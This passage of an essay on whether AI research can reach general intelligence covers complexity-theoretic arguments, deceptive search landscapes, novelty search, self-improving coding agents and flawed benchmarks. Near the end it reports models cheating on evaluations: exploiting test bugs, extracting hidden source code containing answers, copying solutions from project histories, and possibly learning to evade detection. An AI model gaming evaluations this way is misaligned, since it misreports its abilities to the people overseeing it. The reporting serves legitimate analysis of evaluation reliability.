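Guerzhoy finds several problems with this reply. People have limited working memory, so they write down intermediate steps, and a learner that sees these steps may have a much easier task. It is also unclear whether people carry out arbitrary procedures at all. They may stick to procedures that are known or close to known ones, and the training data could include computer code for these.

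We can choose examples that no learner could handle. A *one-time pad* is a cipher that combines a message with a secret random key of the same length. No learner can predict the coded message without the key, even if a human clerk wrote it out by hand. But this doesn't show that the learner lacks human-level intelligence, because other people couldn't predict the message either. Anyone who wants to repair the theorem with such an example has to find behaviour that is too hard to learn and also matters for intelligence.

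The limit on program length is another problem for the proof. In the chance case, no program of length k or less predicts the extra digit, but a longer program might. The proof therefore doesn't cover an engineer with far more memory than the shortest good program needs. Engineers often have this extra memory, and Madhow and Wang's result depends on a network larger than the data require.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning *can* produce AGI, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. His reply came out in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published their paper. In his 2026 survey, Guerzhoy repeats that their theorem proves only that some functions are unlearnable. He still considers the paper exemplary because it set out its argument precisely enough for others to find the gap.

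### Would the theorem rule out what machines have already learned?

If the theorem did apply to human behaviour, the same reasoning would rule out things machines already do. Guerzhoy points out that one could replace "AGI" throughout the proof with "image recognition in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the mathematics. The proof would then imply that learning to label these photographs is intractable. But in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton reported a network that had learned to do it. We could also substitute adding four-digit numbers, Belrose and Pope's example of a rare function that networks learn.

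Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that these tasks are too limited to count. They accept that learning may succeed in very simple situations, but hold that human abilities apply to an unlimited range of them. On that view, we could infer little about human behaviour as a whole from success with photographs of a fixed size.

The trouble with this answer is that they set a low standard for Ingenia. Suppose a system behaves as a person might in 1% of situations and picks at random in the rest. It beats chance by almost a percentage point. If that 1% stays steady as situations get more complicated, the margin is non-negligible and the system meets their standard. So a learner can meet the standard for human behaviour as a whole by doing well in a modest part of it.

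Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing systems fail even this standard, because systems that seem human-like in casual use differ from people under more rigorous testing. But a system can differ from people in many ways and still resemble them far more often than random behaviour would. To support this claim, the tests they cite would have to show performance no better than chance, and a system that labels photographs or continues a sentence well clearly does better than that.

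The theorem describes how the resources needed for learning grow as n increases without limit, so no single success could refute it. For the same reason, it doesn't establish whether learning is feasible at any particular n. The situations people face are limited in size, and so are the computers engineers will have in the next few decades. Supporting the claim that a human-like system is "astronomically unlikely" in that period would require figures for the resources needed at those sizes, which the theorem does not provide.

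### Hard problems with easy cases

Some intractable problems are easy at every size that matters in practice. Imagine one method that takes 1.01^n steps and another that takes n^10 steps:

| n | Steps at 1.01^n | Steps at n^10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 10^20 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 10^30 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10^43 | 10^40 |

By the usual definition, the method that takes 1.01^n steps is intractable and the one that takes n^10 steps is tractable. But at n = 1,000, a computer that does a billion steps a second would finish the intractable method in a fraction of a second and take about 30 trillion years to finish the tractable one. The tractable method becomes faster only once n gets close to 10,000.

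A problem can also be hard in the worst case but easy in typical cases. Suppose a university has to fit 2,000 exams into three time slots so that no student has two exams at once. There are about 10^954 ways to assign the exams to slots. Deciding whether any of them works is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that solves every timetabling problem of this kind.

Now suppose a coin toss determines whether each pair of exams shares a student. Four exams that all clash with one another need four slots, so three slots are not enough. Any four exams contain six pairs, so the chance that all six pairs clash is 1/2^6, or one in 64. A clerk can divide the exams into 500 separate groups of four and check each group, which takes at most 3,000 look-ups. The chance that no group has four exams that all clash is (63/64)^500, or about one in 2,600. In nearly all of these random cases, the clerk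 can quickly prove that three slots are not enough.

The hard timetables still exist, but the clerk almost never meets one. However, which cases are typical depends on where they come from. Real exams clash mostly within departments, so a method that works when coin tosses decide which exams clash may do badly at a real university. It might also do better if real timetables have some other pattern the clerk could use.

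The Ingenia Theorem is a worst-case result, because it requires a method that works for every distribution. Computer scientists do not know how to prove that if NP problems are hard in the worst case, they are also hard in typical cases. Watson (2010) explains part of the reason in *Relativized Worlds Without Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP*. Many proofs in this field would still work if every computer had access to an *oracle*, an imaginary device that instantly answers certain questions. Watson constructed an oracle for which one standard way of linking worst-case and typical difficulty fails, so proofs that work with every oracle cannot establish the link in this way. Other types of proof might, and the proof of Hirahara's hardness result does not carry over to every oracle.

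The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI can do, because its results mainly concern deterministic methods that solve every case of a problem as its size grows. That is a reasonable warning about worst-case theorems, but it is too broad for the whole field. The Ingenia Theorem covers methods that use randomness and methods that only slightly beat chance. Cryptographers also rely on problems that they believe to be hard in typical cases, since a cipher that was secure only in rare cases would be useless.

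### Squark's conjecture

Squark's argument in *Computation complexity of AGI design* does not involve human data at all. Squark asks how hard it is to find the code of a generally intelligent program, and conjectures that such code has high *Levin-Kolmogorov complexity*. For a string of digits x, this quantity is the smallest value of

L(p) + log T(p)

over all programs p that produce x, where L(p) is the length of the program in binary digits and T(p) is the number of steps it takes. With logarithms to base 2, doubling the running time adds one to the total.

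A string of a million 1s has low complexity. A program of perhaps 200 digits can print it in about a million steps, which gives a total of roughly 220. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has complexity of around a million, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

The quantity is related to the number of steps in a blind search. A search that runs every possible program, and gives more time to the shorter ones, needs roughly 2^(L(p) + log T(p)) steps to produce x, so each extra unit of complexity doubles the number of steps. If the simplest way to produce a particular AGI had a complexity of 300, the search would take about 2 × 10^90 steps.

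Squark offers analogies for the conjecture, not a proof. One is to *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far. No computer can carry it out in full, and a version that limits each program to T steps takes roughly T × 2^T steps. Squark thinks general intelligence involves something similar, because people are good at finding many kinds of patterns.

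In the comments, one reader replied that general intelligence is easy to write down. A version of AIXI, an agent described by the theorist Marcus Hutter, with limits on time and program length would fit into a few hundred lines of code. Squark answered that this version is useless in practice because it tries every program of a given length on each step. To match a human brain, it could be slower by a factor of 2^n, where n is the length of a program that emulates the brain. Another reader added that trying everything is the best approach only for the patternless problems that the no-free-lunch theorems average over, and called it ridiculous to assume that real problems are like that.

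Other commenters objected to the measure itself because it counts only the logarithm of the running time, so even an enormous computation adds very little. One estimated that a search lasting 2^100 years would add about 160 units, compared with the several kilobytes needed to state a large problem. That commenter recommended adding the running time instead of its logarithm, so that the measure would reflect how hard a search is.

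A more serious objection is that high complexity does not make something hard to produce. Anyone can make a string of very high complexity by tossing a coin a million times. Producing one *particular* string of that kind would be extremely hard, but an engineer does not need a particular AGI. As the commenter put it, we want any solution, not the shortest one. Squark replied that the conjecture concerned Levin-Kolmogorov complexity, which takes running time into account, unlike ordinary Kolmogorov complexity. This does not answer the objection, because the coin tosses have high complexity on both measures. To show that an AGI is hard to find, Squark would also need to show that suitable programs are rare and that nothing guides a search towards them.

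Several commenters pointed out that simple rules of thumb often find good solutions to NP-hard problems, such as planning a short route through hundreds of cities. Squark replied that limits on computation apply to rules of thumb as much as to exact methods, and another commenter noted that for some problems even a rough answer is infeasible to compute if P ≠ NP. Both points are correct, but neither shows that AGI design is one of those problems. Squark had conceded that human-level AI might be feasible despite a proof of hardness, but would still take such a proof as some evidence that it is not.

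Squark also has to explain why people exist if their kind of intelligence is so hard to produce, and attributes their existence to luck. Guerzhoy raises the same problem for anyone who thinks no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language. He would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than believe that something so unlikely happened.

Whether prediction in general is feasible depends partly on how hard typical cases are. Hirahara and Nanashima have constructed a method that can predict data from any unknown source that a computer could run within a given time. The method is fast if computers can quickly calculate *time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity*, a relative of Squark's measure, in typical cases. That would be bad for cryptography, because the method could also predict the output of ciphers.

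One of Squark's commenters used ciphers to argue that such measures set too high a standard for an intelligent system. A good cipher's output has low Levin-Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program and a short key produce it quickly, yet no known method can predict it without the key. Squark compared this to an exam with some impossible questions, which don't affect the ranking because every candidate gets them wrong. If so, an AGI can get them wrong too. The commenter also argued that a human-level system would not need to be the "magic wand" that Squark thought mathematics might forbid, because people aren't magic wands either.

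## Can measured progress lead the search away from general intelligence?

Measured progress can lead a search away from its target. It is easy to build problems where this nearly always happens, but much harder to tell whether AI development is one of them. Squark and van Rooij and colleagues both asked how much computation the search would need. But engineers could have all the computing power they wanted, see their scores rise every year, and still be pursuing an approach that would never lead to general intelligence.

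### A score that misleads

Researchers first defined deception for *genetic algorithms*, programs that search by imitating evolution. Such a program keeps a population of designs, usually strings of binary digits, and breeds from those that score well. Each new string takes some digits from one parent and the rest from another. The hope is that small groups of good digits, or "building blocks", will combine into good strings. In 1987, David Goldberg described problems where this fails. According to *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), he called a problem deceptive if combining its small building blocks does not lead to the best solution.

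A simple example is a *trap function* that scores a string of 40 binary digits, divided into ten blocks of four. A block of four 1s scores 4 points. Any other block scores 3 minus the number of 1s in it, so 0000 scores 3 and 0111 scores 0. The best string is all 1s and scores 40.

Suppose we fix some of the digits in a block and average its score over every way of filling in the rest:

| Digits fixed | Average score if they are all 0 | Average score if they are all 1 |
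|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |

The 0s score better until all four digits are in place, so a genetic algorithm that combines whatever has scored well so far will tend to collect 0s.

*Steepest ascent* has the same problem. This method tests a change to each of the 40 digits, makes the one change that raises the score most, and repeats until no change helps. A block that initially has three 1s gains 4 points when its 0 becomes a 1, so it ends as 1111. A block with one or two 1s gains a point whenever it loses a 1, so it ends as 0000. Of the 16 possible blocks, one has four 1s and four have three, so a random block has a 5 in 16 chance of ending as 1111. The chance that all ten blocks do so is (5/16)^10, or about 1 in 113,000. Climbs from random starts end at local optima that average about 33 points.

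The odds are worse if the climber chooses at random among all the changes that raise the score. A block with three 1s has four such changes, and only one of them leads to 1111. The chance of reaching the best string then falls to 1 in 8^10, or about one in a billion. But someone who knows where the blocks begin and end can solve them one at a time, in at most 10 × 16 = 160 tries.

Even without this knowledge, repeated steepest ascent from new random strings would succeed after about 61 million tries on average, counting every change it tests. Drawing whole strings at random would take about 1.1 trillion. Whether a problem is deceptive therefore depends partly on the search method, so anyone who calls the landscape of AI designs deceptive needs to say which method it would mislead.

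Lehman and Stanley define deception more loosely than Goldberg does, calling a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable time. This would include the lock whose 28 dials must all be right at once, even though a thief gets no information from it and so cannot be misled. On this definition, "deceptive" comes close to meaning "hard". They also report that specialists disagree about how much deception matters. Some think the field has overemphasised it, while one concluded that every challenging problem contains some.

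### Rewarding whatever is new

Lehman and Stanley tested whether a search could get around deception by ignoring the objective. Their *novelty search* rewards a design for behaving differently from earlier ones. The program compares each design's behaviour with the most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past designs that were unusual when they appeared. The greater the average distance, the more likely the design is to have offspring.

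In one set of experiments, a small neural network steered a simulated robot through a maze. Six sensors measured the distance to nearby walls, and four showed the rough direction of the goal. One version of the search program rewarded robots for finishing a short straight-line distance from the goal, so a dead end next to the goal was a local optimum. A second version rewarded novelty, meaning that robots scored well for finishing where few others had. A third rewarded robots at random. Each run could test up to 250,000 robots.

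Another experiment evolved networks to make a two-legged robot walk as far as possible in 15 simulated seconds. The novelty version compared the robots' positions at each second.

| Task | Runs per method | Novelty | Objective | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 40 | 40 solved | 40 solved | 21 solved |
| Hard maze | 40 | 39 solved | 3 solved | 4 solved |
| Hard maze with two walls removed | 100 | 5 solved | 2 solved | – |
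| Walking | 50 | 4.04 m on average | 2.88 m on average | – |

On the hard maze, rewarding robots for getting close to the goal worked no better than rewarding them at random. On the medium maze, rewarding closeness worked every time but needed about three times as many robots as novelty search.

Rewarding distance can mislead a search for robots that walk. Early robots all fall over, and one that swings its legs rhythmically may fall sooner than one that topples forwards, so the reward can eliminate the rhythm that walking needs. About 80% of the runs that rewarded novelty found a rhythmic gait. More than 40% of the runs that rewarded distance settled on a gait of fewer than four steps.

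Novelty search did badly when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's walls. A robot could then wander into the empty space outside and finish somewhere new each time without learning anything about the maze. They expect similar trouble with tasks such as classifying patterns, where nothing limits the number of useless ways to be different. Novelty search also doesn't reward refining a solution once it has found one. When another researcher repeated the maze experiment, novelty alone found solutions fastest, but novelty combined with the objective found more exact ones. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than pursuing an objective.

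Novelty search also depends on knowledge that the experimenters supplied. They chose to describe a robot's behaviour by where it finished, which is what matters in a maze. When they described it only by its distance from the goal, so that robots in different places could count as the same, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting* (2022) describes novelty search, when applied to finding paths, as essentially a variant of a well-known algorithm that does have a goal. Nobody knows which description of an AI system's behaviour would be as useful in a search for general intelligence as a robot's final position is in a maze.

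### Breeding bacteria for their IQ

Clune thinks a search for general intelligence would run into the same problem. He doubts that anyone can define intelligence or measure it, as the obvious plan of rewarding increases in measured intelligence would require. Even if someone did, he expects the reward would be "highly sparse and deceptive".

A *sparse* reward is the same almost everywhere, so it can't guide the search. Clune borrows Stanley and Lehman's example of trying to evolve human-level intelligence by breeding the bacteria that do best on IQ tests. All the bacteria would fail equally, and the test would be useless until something about as clever as a child had evolved.

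Clune considers deception the more serious problem, because designs would get different scores, but the wrong ones would score higher. He compares this to technology, where a prize offered a few centuries ago for producing energy with lower carbon emissions would not have led anyone to nuclear power. Rewarding engineers for heating food faster would not have led to the microwave oven either, because that came from work on radar.

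Clune's remedy is *open-ended search*, which keeps producing new things without a final goal. The program would generate both environments and agents that can handle them, and Clune expects that one of these agents would eventually be generally intelligent. He and his colleagues built a small example called POET, which evolves obstacle courses along with two-legged robots that try to cross them. When a robot does well on a course, the program makes an altered copy of the course and keeps it if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current robots.

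Robots can also move between courses. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* describes a robot that had learned to cross flat ground while dragging its knee. It had to learn to walk upright on a course with tree stumps, and it was much faster when it returned to flat ground. The knee-dragging gait was a local optimum that it might never have escaped with more practice on the flat course.

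POET can make only obstacle courses, so a robot trained in them won't learn to write poetry. A more general program would need a way to decide which new environments are worth keeping, and Clune calls how to do this a wide open question. His remedy therefore replaces the problem of scoring intelligence with the problem of scoring environments, which may be easier but is still unsolved.

The bacteria example shows that a test can be useless when a search is very far from its goal, but not that the test stays useless as the search gets closer. Clune accepts that rewarding a specific skill can work when the learner does not have far to go. Modern language models answer some human exam questions correctly and others incorrectly, so their scores distinguish better models from worse ones. For these systems, the point about sparse rewards is much weaker, but the one about deceptive rewards still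 stands.

### Do ambitious goals hide the way to them?

In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman extend the argument from computer search to science, education and art. They claim that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal usually don't resemble the goal, so people who aim straight for it tend to discard them. Lehman and Stanley's earlier paper compares this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. You have to push them together to get out, which looks like the wrong direction.

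Stanley's favourite example comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing one of 15 variations on an image to be the parent of the next 15. According to Quanta Magazine, Stanley was breeding an alien face when its eyes moved down and began to look like wheels. He carried on and ended up with a picture of a sports car, which he thinks he might never have reached if he had set out to make a car. When he traced the ancestry of other good images on the site, he found that nearly all had come from images that looked completely different.

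He sees the same pattern in technology and evolution. He says that if someone had shown a laptop to the people developing vacuum tubes and told them to work on that instead, we would have neither vacuum tubes nor laptops. Humans descend from flatworms, which were not intelligent but had matching left and right sides, and nobody looking at a flatworm would have guessed that this symmetry had anything to do with Shakespeare.

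These examples are all successes traced back to their ancestors. They show that some great results had unlikely ancestors, but not how often unlikely ancestors lead to great results. A fair test would also count the Picbreeder images that visitors bred for a while and then abandoned.

Most of the people in these stories also had goals. Stanley didn't plan to make a car at first, but he began selecting for one once he saw the wheels. The engineers who developed vacuum tubes wanted better radios and telephones. Stanley and Lehman also cite Elvis Presley, whose sound emerged while he and his band played around in the studio. *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting* replies that the band had an objective, to record a good song. The examples are better evidence for letting many people pursue different goals than for having no goals.

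*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) takes a more moderate position than the book. It accepts that objectives can be useful, and proposes that novelty search produce a range of candidates and a person pick out the promising ones. This assumes that people can sometimes recognise a stepping stone when they see one, even if they couldn't have described it in advance.

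If Stanley and Lehman are right that nobody can identify the stepping stones in advance, then a sceptic can't know that language models lead away from general intelligence. The argument gives us a reason to be unsure where current progress leads, but not to think that it leads nowhere.

### More weights and more feedback

A common reply is that large neural networks rarely get stuck because they have so many weights to adjust. Gradient descent can stall at a point where the slope of the error is zero, but it is stuck there only if the error rises in every direction. If the error were equally likely to rise or fall in each direction, independently of the others, a network with two weights would get stuck at one in four such points. With 100 weights, the figure would be about one in 10^30, and large models have billions of weights.

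Real directions are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative. The trap function has 40 digits to change, but it still has 1,024 local optima, because every combination of 0000 and 1111 blocks is a local optimum. Adding more blocks makes the function harder to climb, since extra directions help only if some of them lead out of a local optimum.

The reply explains fairly well why training reaches a low error, but it is a much weaker answer to Clune, who worries that the score itself favours the wrong designs. If a system without general intelligence has the lowest error, training could escape every local optimum and still not produce general intelligence. The reply also applies only to the network's weights. Developers choose architectures, training data and learning methods too, and they can't adjust all of these by following a smooth slope.

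A second reply is that predicting text provides far more feedback than an IQ test would. During training, a language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and is scored on the probability it gave to the word that actually came. An untrained network may treat 50,000 words as equally likely. Its score improves when it learns that "the" is more common than "theodolite", and improves again when it picks up some grammar. It can keep improving as it learns facts, styles and patterns of argument. Unlike the bacteria, the network gets a useful signal from the beginning, for every word.

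In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions and receives rewards. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) explains that such an agent can settle into a habit that earns a small reward and never discover a larger one. In many environments, it also gets no reward until it has already done what the designers want. In *supervised learning*, which includes text prediction, the computer can instead measure an error on every example.

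But Jiang and colleagues do not think plentiful feedback is enough. A fixed collection of text leaves things out and goes out of date. They give the example of a virtual assistant that answers questions and runs errands online, which would soon know nothing of new products or events if it learned only from a fixed collection of conversations. Reinforcement learning in a fixed simulator has a similar limit, since the agent can learn only what the simulator can present. They argue that the system, or the people who build it, must keep looking for new data at the edge of what the system can already do.

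The paper also defines general intelligence in an unusual way. One model is more general than another if it performs acceptably on more tasks and does at least as well on every task the other can do acceptably. The goal is a system that keeps becoming more general, which need not be at human level at any particular time. The argument is therefore about how progress might stall, and it does not establish how far training on a very large fixed collection can go.

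Text prediction largely answers the worry about sparse rewards, but only partly answers the worry about deceptive ones, because steady improvement can still lead to the wrong kind of system, as Bender and Koller fear. A model might keep getting better at predicting text without gaining the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks, and its developers would need some other test to find out whether it had gained that ability.

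### Searches that keep their failures

Researchers can also change what they are aiming for. They can drop a test that is no longer informative, return to an old idea, or pursue several ideas at once. This makes them less likely to get stuck than a hill-climbing program, which follows a single score until no small change improves it.

Recent experiments with self-modifying AI systems show how a search can do some of this automatically. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a *coding agent*, a language model with tools that let it edit software. The agent rewrote its own code to produce a new version, which was then scored on a programming test. The language model inside it stayed the same. The program kept an archive of every version that could still edit code. It usually chose high-scoring versions with few offspring as parents, but any version in the archive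 could be chosen.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, up from 20% at the start. Two of its ancestors, created in rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but their descendants went on to beat every earlier agent. A search that rejected every version scoring below its parent would have discarded both.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the program without the archive, and it did worse. However, that version always built on its most recent working agent, even if an earlier one had been better. The comparison therefore shows that keeping old designs is better than forgetting them, but not that it is better than always building on the best design so far.

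Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, compared the scores that two earlier methods used to choose parent agents with how good the descendants turned out to be. The correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so an agent's own score was a poor guide to its potential.

Wang and colleagues' solution was to judge each agent by its whole family. Suppose agent A passes 3 tests out of 10 and its two offspring pass 6 and 7, so the family passes 16 out of 30, or 53%. Agent B passes 5 out of 10, but its offspring pass only 4 and 3, so its family passes 40%. Ranking agents by individual score favors B as a parent, while ranking them by family score favors A. The family score correlated with later success at 0.63 and 0.78 on the two benchmarks they used. On a checked version of SWE-bench, their method reached 56.7%, compared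 with 50% and 53.3% for the earlier methods, and used less processor time.

These results support a mild form of the worry about misleading scores. In the trap function, the unfinished block closest to the best solution has the lowest score. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents with higher scores tended to have better descendants, but the score predicted this only weakly. They improved on it by measuring something closer to what they wanted.

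Later projects have mostly continued in this direction, still measuring progress but trying to get better signals. Zhang and colleagues had assumed that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself. *Hyperagents* (2026) relies less on this assumption by letting agents work on other kinds of task and rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. It still keeps an archive of stepping stones. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes a system in which a reviewing agent evolves alongside the coding agent and gives it extra feedback before the full test.

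All this work explores a small part of the design space. Zhang's team and Wang's team both changed the code around an existing language model and scored the results on programming tests. Their experiments show that a search can get past some misleading scores in that region. But general intelligence might lie elsewhere, behind larger drops in score that no archive would help with, because an archive preserves only the designs that somebody has thought to try.

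Human researchers face this limit too, and they also need funding. Stanley first proposed Picbreeder to the US National Science Foundation, which rejected it because the objective was unclear, according to Quanta Magazine. One rejection proves little, but it illustrates how researchers who are free in principle to change their goals may not get funding to do so. They also have to notice that something is wrong, which is difficult if a flawed system keeps passing their tests.

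As AI systems take over more of the search, how they search will also matter. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) tested language models on problems where they had to propose successive solutions and learn from the scores. The models searched greedily and stayed within a small area. This worked well enough when a problem had many good local optima, but on physical design tasks where the best solution was isolated, they did worse than CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary method that explores more widely. A greedy search for general intelligence might therefore succeed if many designs would work, but is more likely to fail if the only good ones are isolated.

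## Could a flawed system pass for a general one?

A flawed system could pass for a general one, because it can pass its tests for the wrong reasons. In 2026, evaluators found serious faults in several well-known tests. How much these faults hinder the search for general intelligence depends on what researchers do after a system passes.

### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues hold that any AI system people build in the next few decades will be a decoy at best. They derive this from the Ingenia Theorem, which nobody has shown to apply to human behaviour. The claim could still be true without the theorem, but its supporters would then have to defend it by examining particular systems.

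Some of their evidence doesn't depend on the theorem. Besides the stricter tests that set AI systems apart from people, they cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that abilities which seemed to emerge as models grew often resulted from how researchers scored them. For example, suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer. If it gets each digit right 80% of the time, it gets the whole answer right only 11% of the time. If it improves to 99% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 90% of the time. A researcher who scores only whole answers will see a sudden leap, even if the model's accuracy per digit improved steadily.

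Van Rooij and colleagues also point out that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. One program sorts a list by swapping neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, while another inserts each item into its place among those already sorted. Both return the same list, so we can't tell from the result which program produced it. Similarly, a system that gives human-like answers may not think as people do.

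This is a good argument against "makeism", their word for the belief that building a mind is enough to explain one. A psychologist who treated a decoy as a model of human thought would learn the wrong things about people. But an engineer may only want a machine that can do intellectual work, and would count one that did most of it as a general intelligence even if it worked in an unhuman way and the psychologist called it a decoy. The premise that flawed designs pass for general ones therefore requires a different failure, in which a system passes tests of general ability without having it.

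Van Rooij and colleagues add that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is not testing it critically enough. This is sensible advice for designing tests, but as an argument it would make the decoy claim impossible to refute, because any test a system passed would count as too easy.

### Passing for the wrong reason

A student who knows nothing about a subject can pass a multiple-choice exam if the longest answer is usually the right one. Researchers call the equivalent in AI *shortcut learning*, where a system relies on a pattern that works on the test but has little to do with the ability the test is meant to measure.

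*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) collects several possible cases. Some language models did worse on a popular set of school maths problems when researchers changed only the numbers. Others did well at ordinary arithmetic but struggled in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies, but the method is still useful. If a change that shouldn't matter lowers the score, the system was probably relying on whatever was changed.

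An AI system may also score well on a test because it has seen the problems before. Language models learn from vast amounts of text, which can include test problems and their solutions. Researchers call this *contamination*. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the software-repair test SWE-bench, and AI companies used it widely to measure progress. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that the test was increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

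The marking was also faulty. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that had never seen the answers might therefore struggle to score much above 84%, however good it was at programming, so a higher score could reflect memory as well as skill.

SWE-bench Pro has similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. OpenAI has withdrawn its endorsement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the software projects' change histories.

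Copying of this kind can change a result enormously. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long a skilled person would take. But the model often cheated, either by exploiting bugs in the test or by using methods that the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR got three very different results, depending on how it scored these attempts:

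| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of the estimates robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other scores that OpenAI supplied.

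A model that cheats by finding a hidden answer isn't necessarily weak, but its success is evidence of a different skill from the one METR wanted to measure. METR may also have missed some cheating, which its standard method would count as success. It warns that if future models show fewer signs of bad behaviour, they may have learned to evade detection.

### One model, two scores

Even without cheating, the same model can get very different scores on the same test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports results for OpenAI's flagship model with two *harnesses* (the software that connects a model to the games) in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

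With the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects, Astra's best score was 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, it reached 99.9%. The harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result with the Standard harness.

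Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison that mixed the two kinds of score, setting Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparison greatly exaggerated the difference between the models.

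A low score can be as misleading as a high one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol did far better once it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. On one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness. Someone who had seen only the leaderboard might have wrongly concluded that Sol was unable to complete the game.

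Astra's result is hard to dismiss as a trick, because with the Provider Adapter it needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling Astra the best model ARC Prize had ever tested. Yet ARC Prize adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. When it launched the test, it also warned that a top score would not prove general intelligence.

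### How much a pass is worth

If generally intelligent systems are rare among those tested, most of the systems that pass even a good test can be flawed. For example, if 1 in 1,000 candidates is general, a pool of 100,000 contains 100 general systems and 99,900 flawed ones. A test that passes 99% of the general systems and 5% of the flawed ones would pass 99 general systems and 4,995 flawed ones. A system that passes would therefore have only about a 1.9% chance of being general.

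More tests help a great deal if their errors are independent, meaning that a flawed system which fools one test is no more likely than other flawed systems to fool the next:

| Tests passed | General systems left | Flawed systems left | Chance that a remaining system is general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 99 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 2 | 98 | 250 | 28% |
| 3 | 97 | 12 | 89% |

But tests often have flaws in common. Suppose that 1% of the flawed systems have a trick that works on every test of this type, such as finding where the software stores the answers. The rest pass only by luck, often enough that 5% of all flawed systems pass any one test. After three tests, nearly all the systems that relied on luck have failed at least once, but the 999 with the trick remain. A system that passes all three now has about a 9% chance of being general. A fourth test of the same type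 would leave that chance at about 9%, so raising it requires a different type of test, on which the trick fails.

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro may both have overstated models' programming ability. Both take their tasks from real software projects, so a model that remembered those projects could do well on both without being as good a programmer as its scores suggested. High scores on both would then be only slightly better evidence of ability than a high score on one.

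The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If 1 candidate in 10 were general, passing the test once would raise the chance that a candidate is general to 69%. Nobody knows the true figure, and we can't infer it from the share of all possible programs that are general, because engineers don't test programs at random.

### Two identical skulls

All these tests measure a system's behaviour. Kumar, Clune, Stanley and Lehman suspect that a system can behave perfectly and still be badly organised inside. To illustrate this, they compared two small neural networks that draw the same picture of a skull.

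The first network came from Picbreeder, the website where visitors bred pictures. It receives the position of a point and returns the point's colour, so the finished picture shows its response to every possible input. Kumar and colleagues then took a second network with the same architecture but random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. It succeeded, so no test of the colours it returns could distinguish it from the first.

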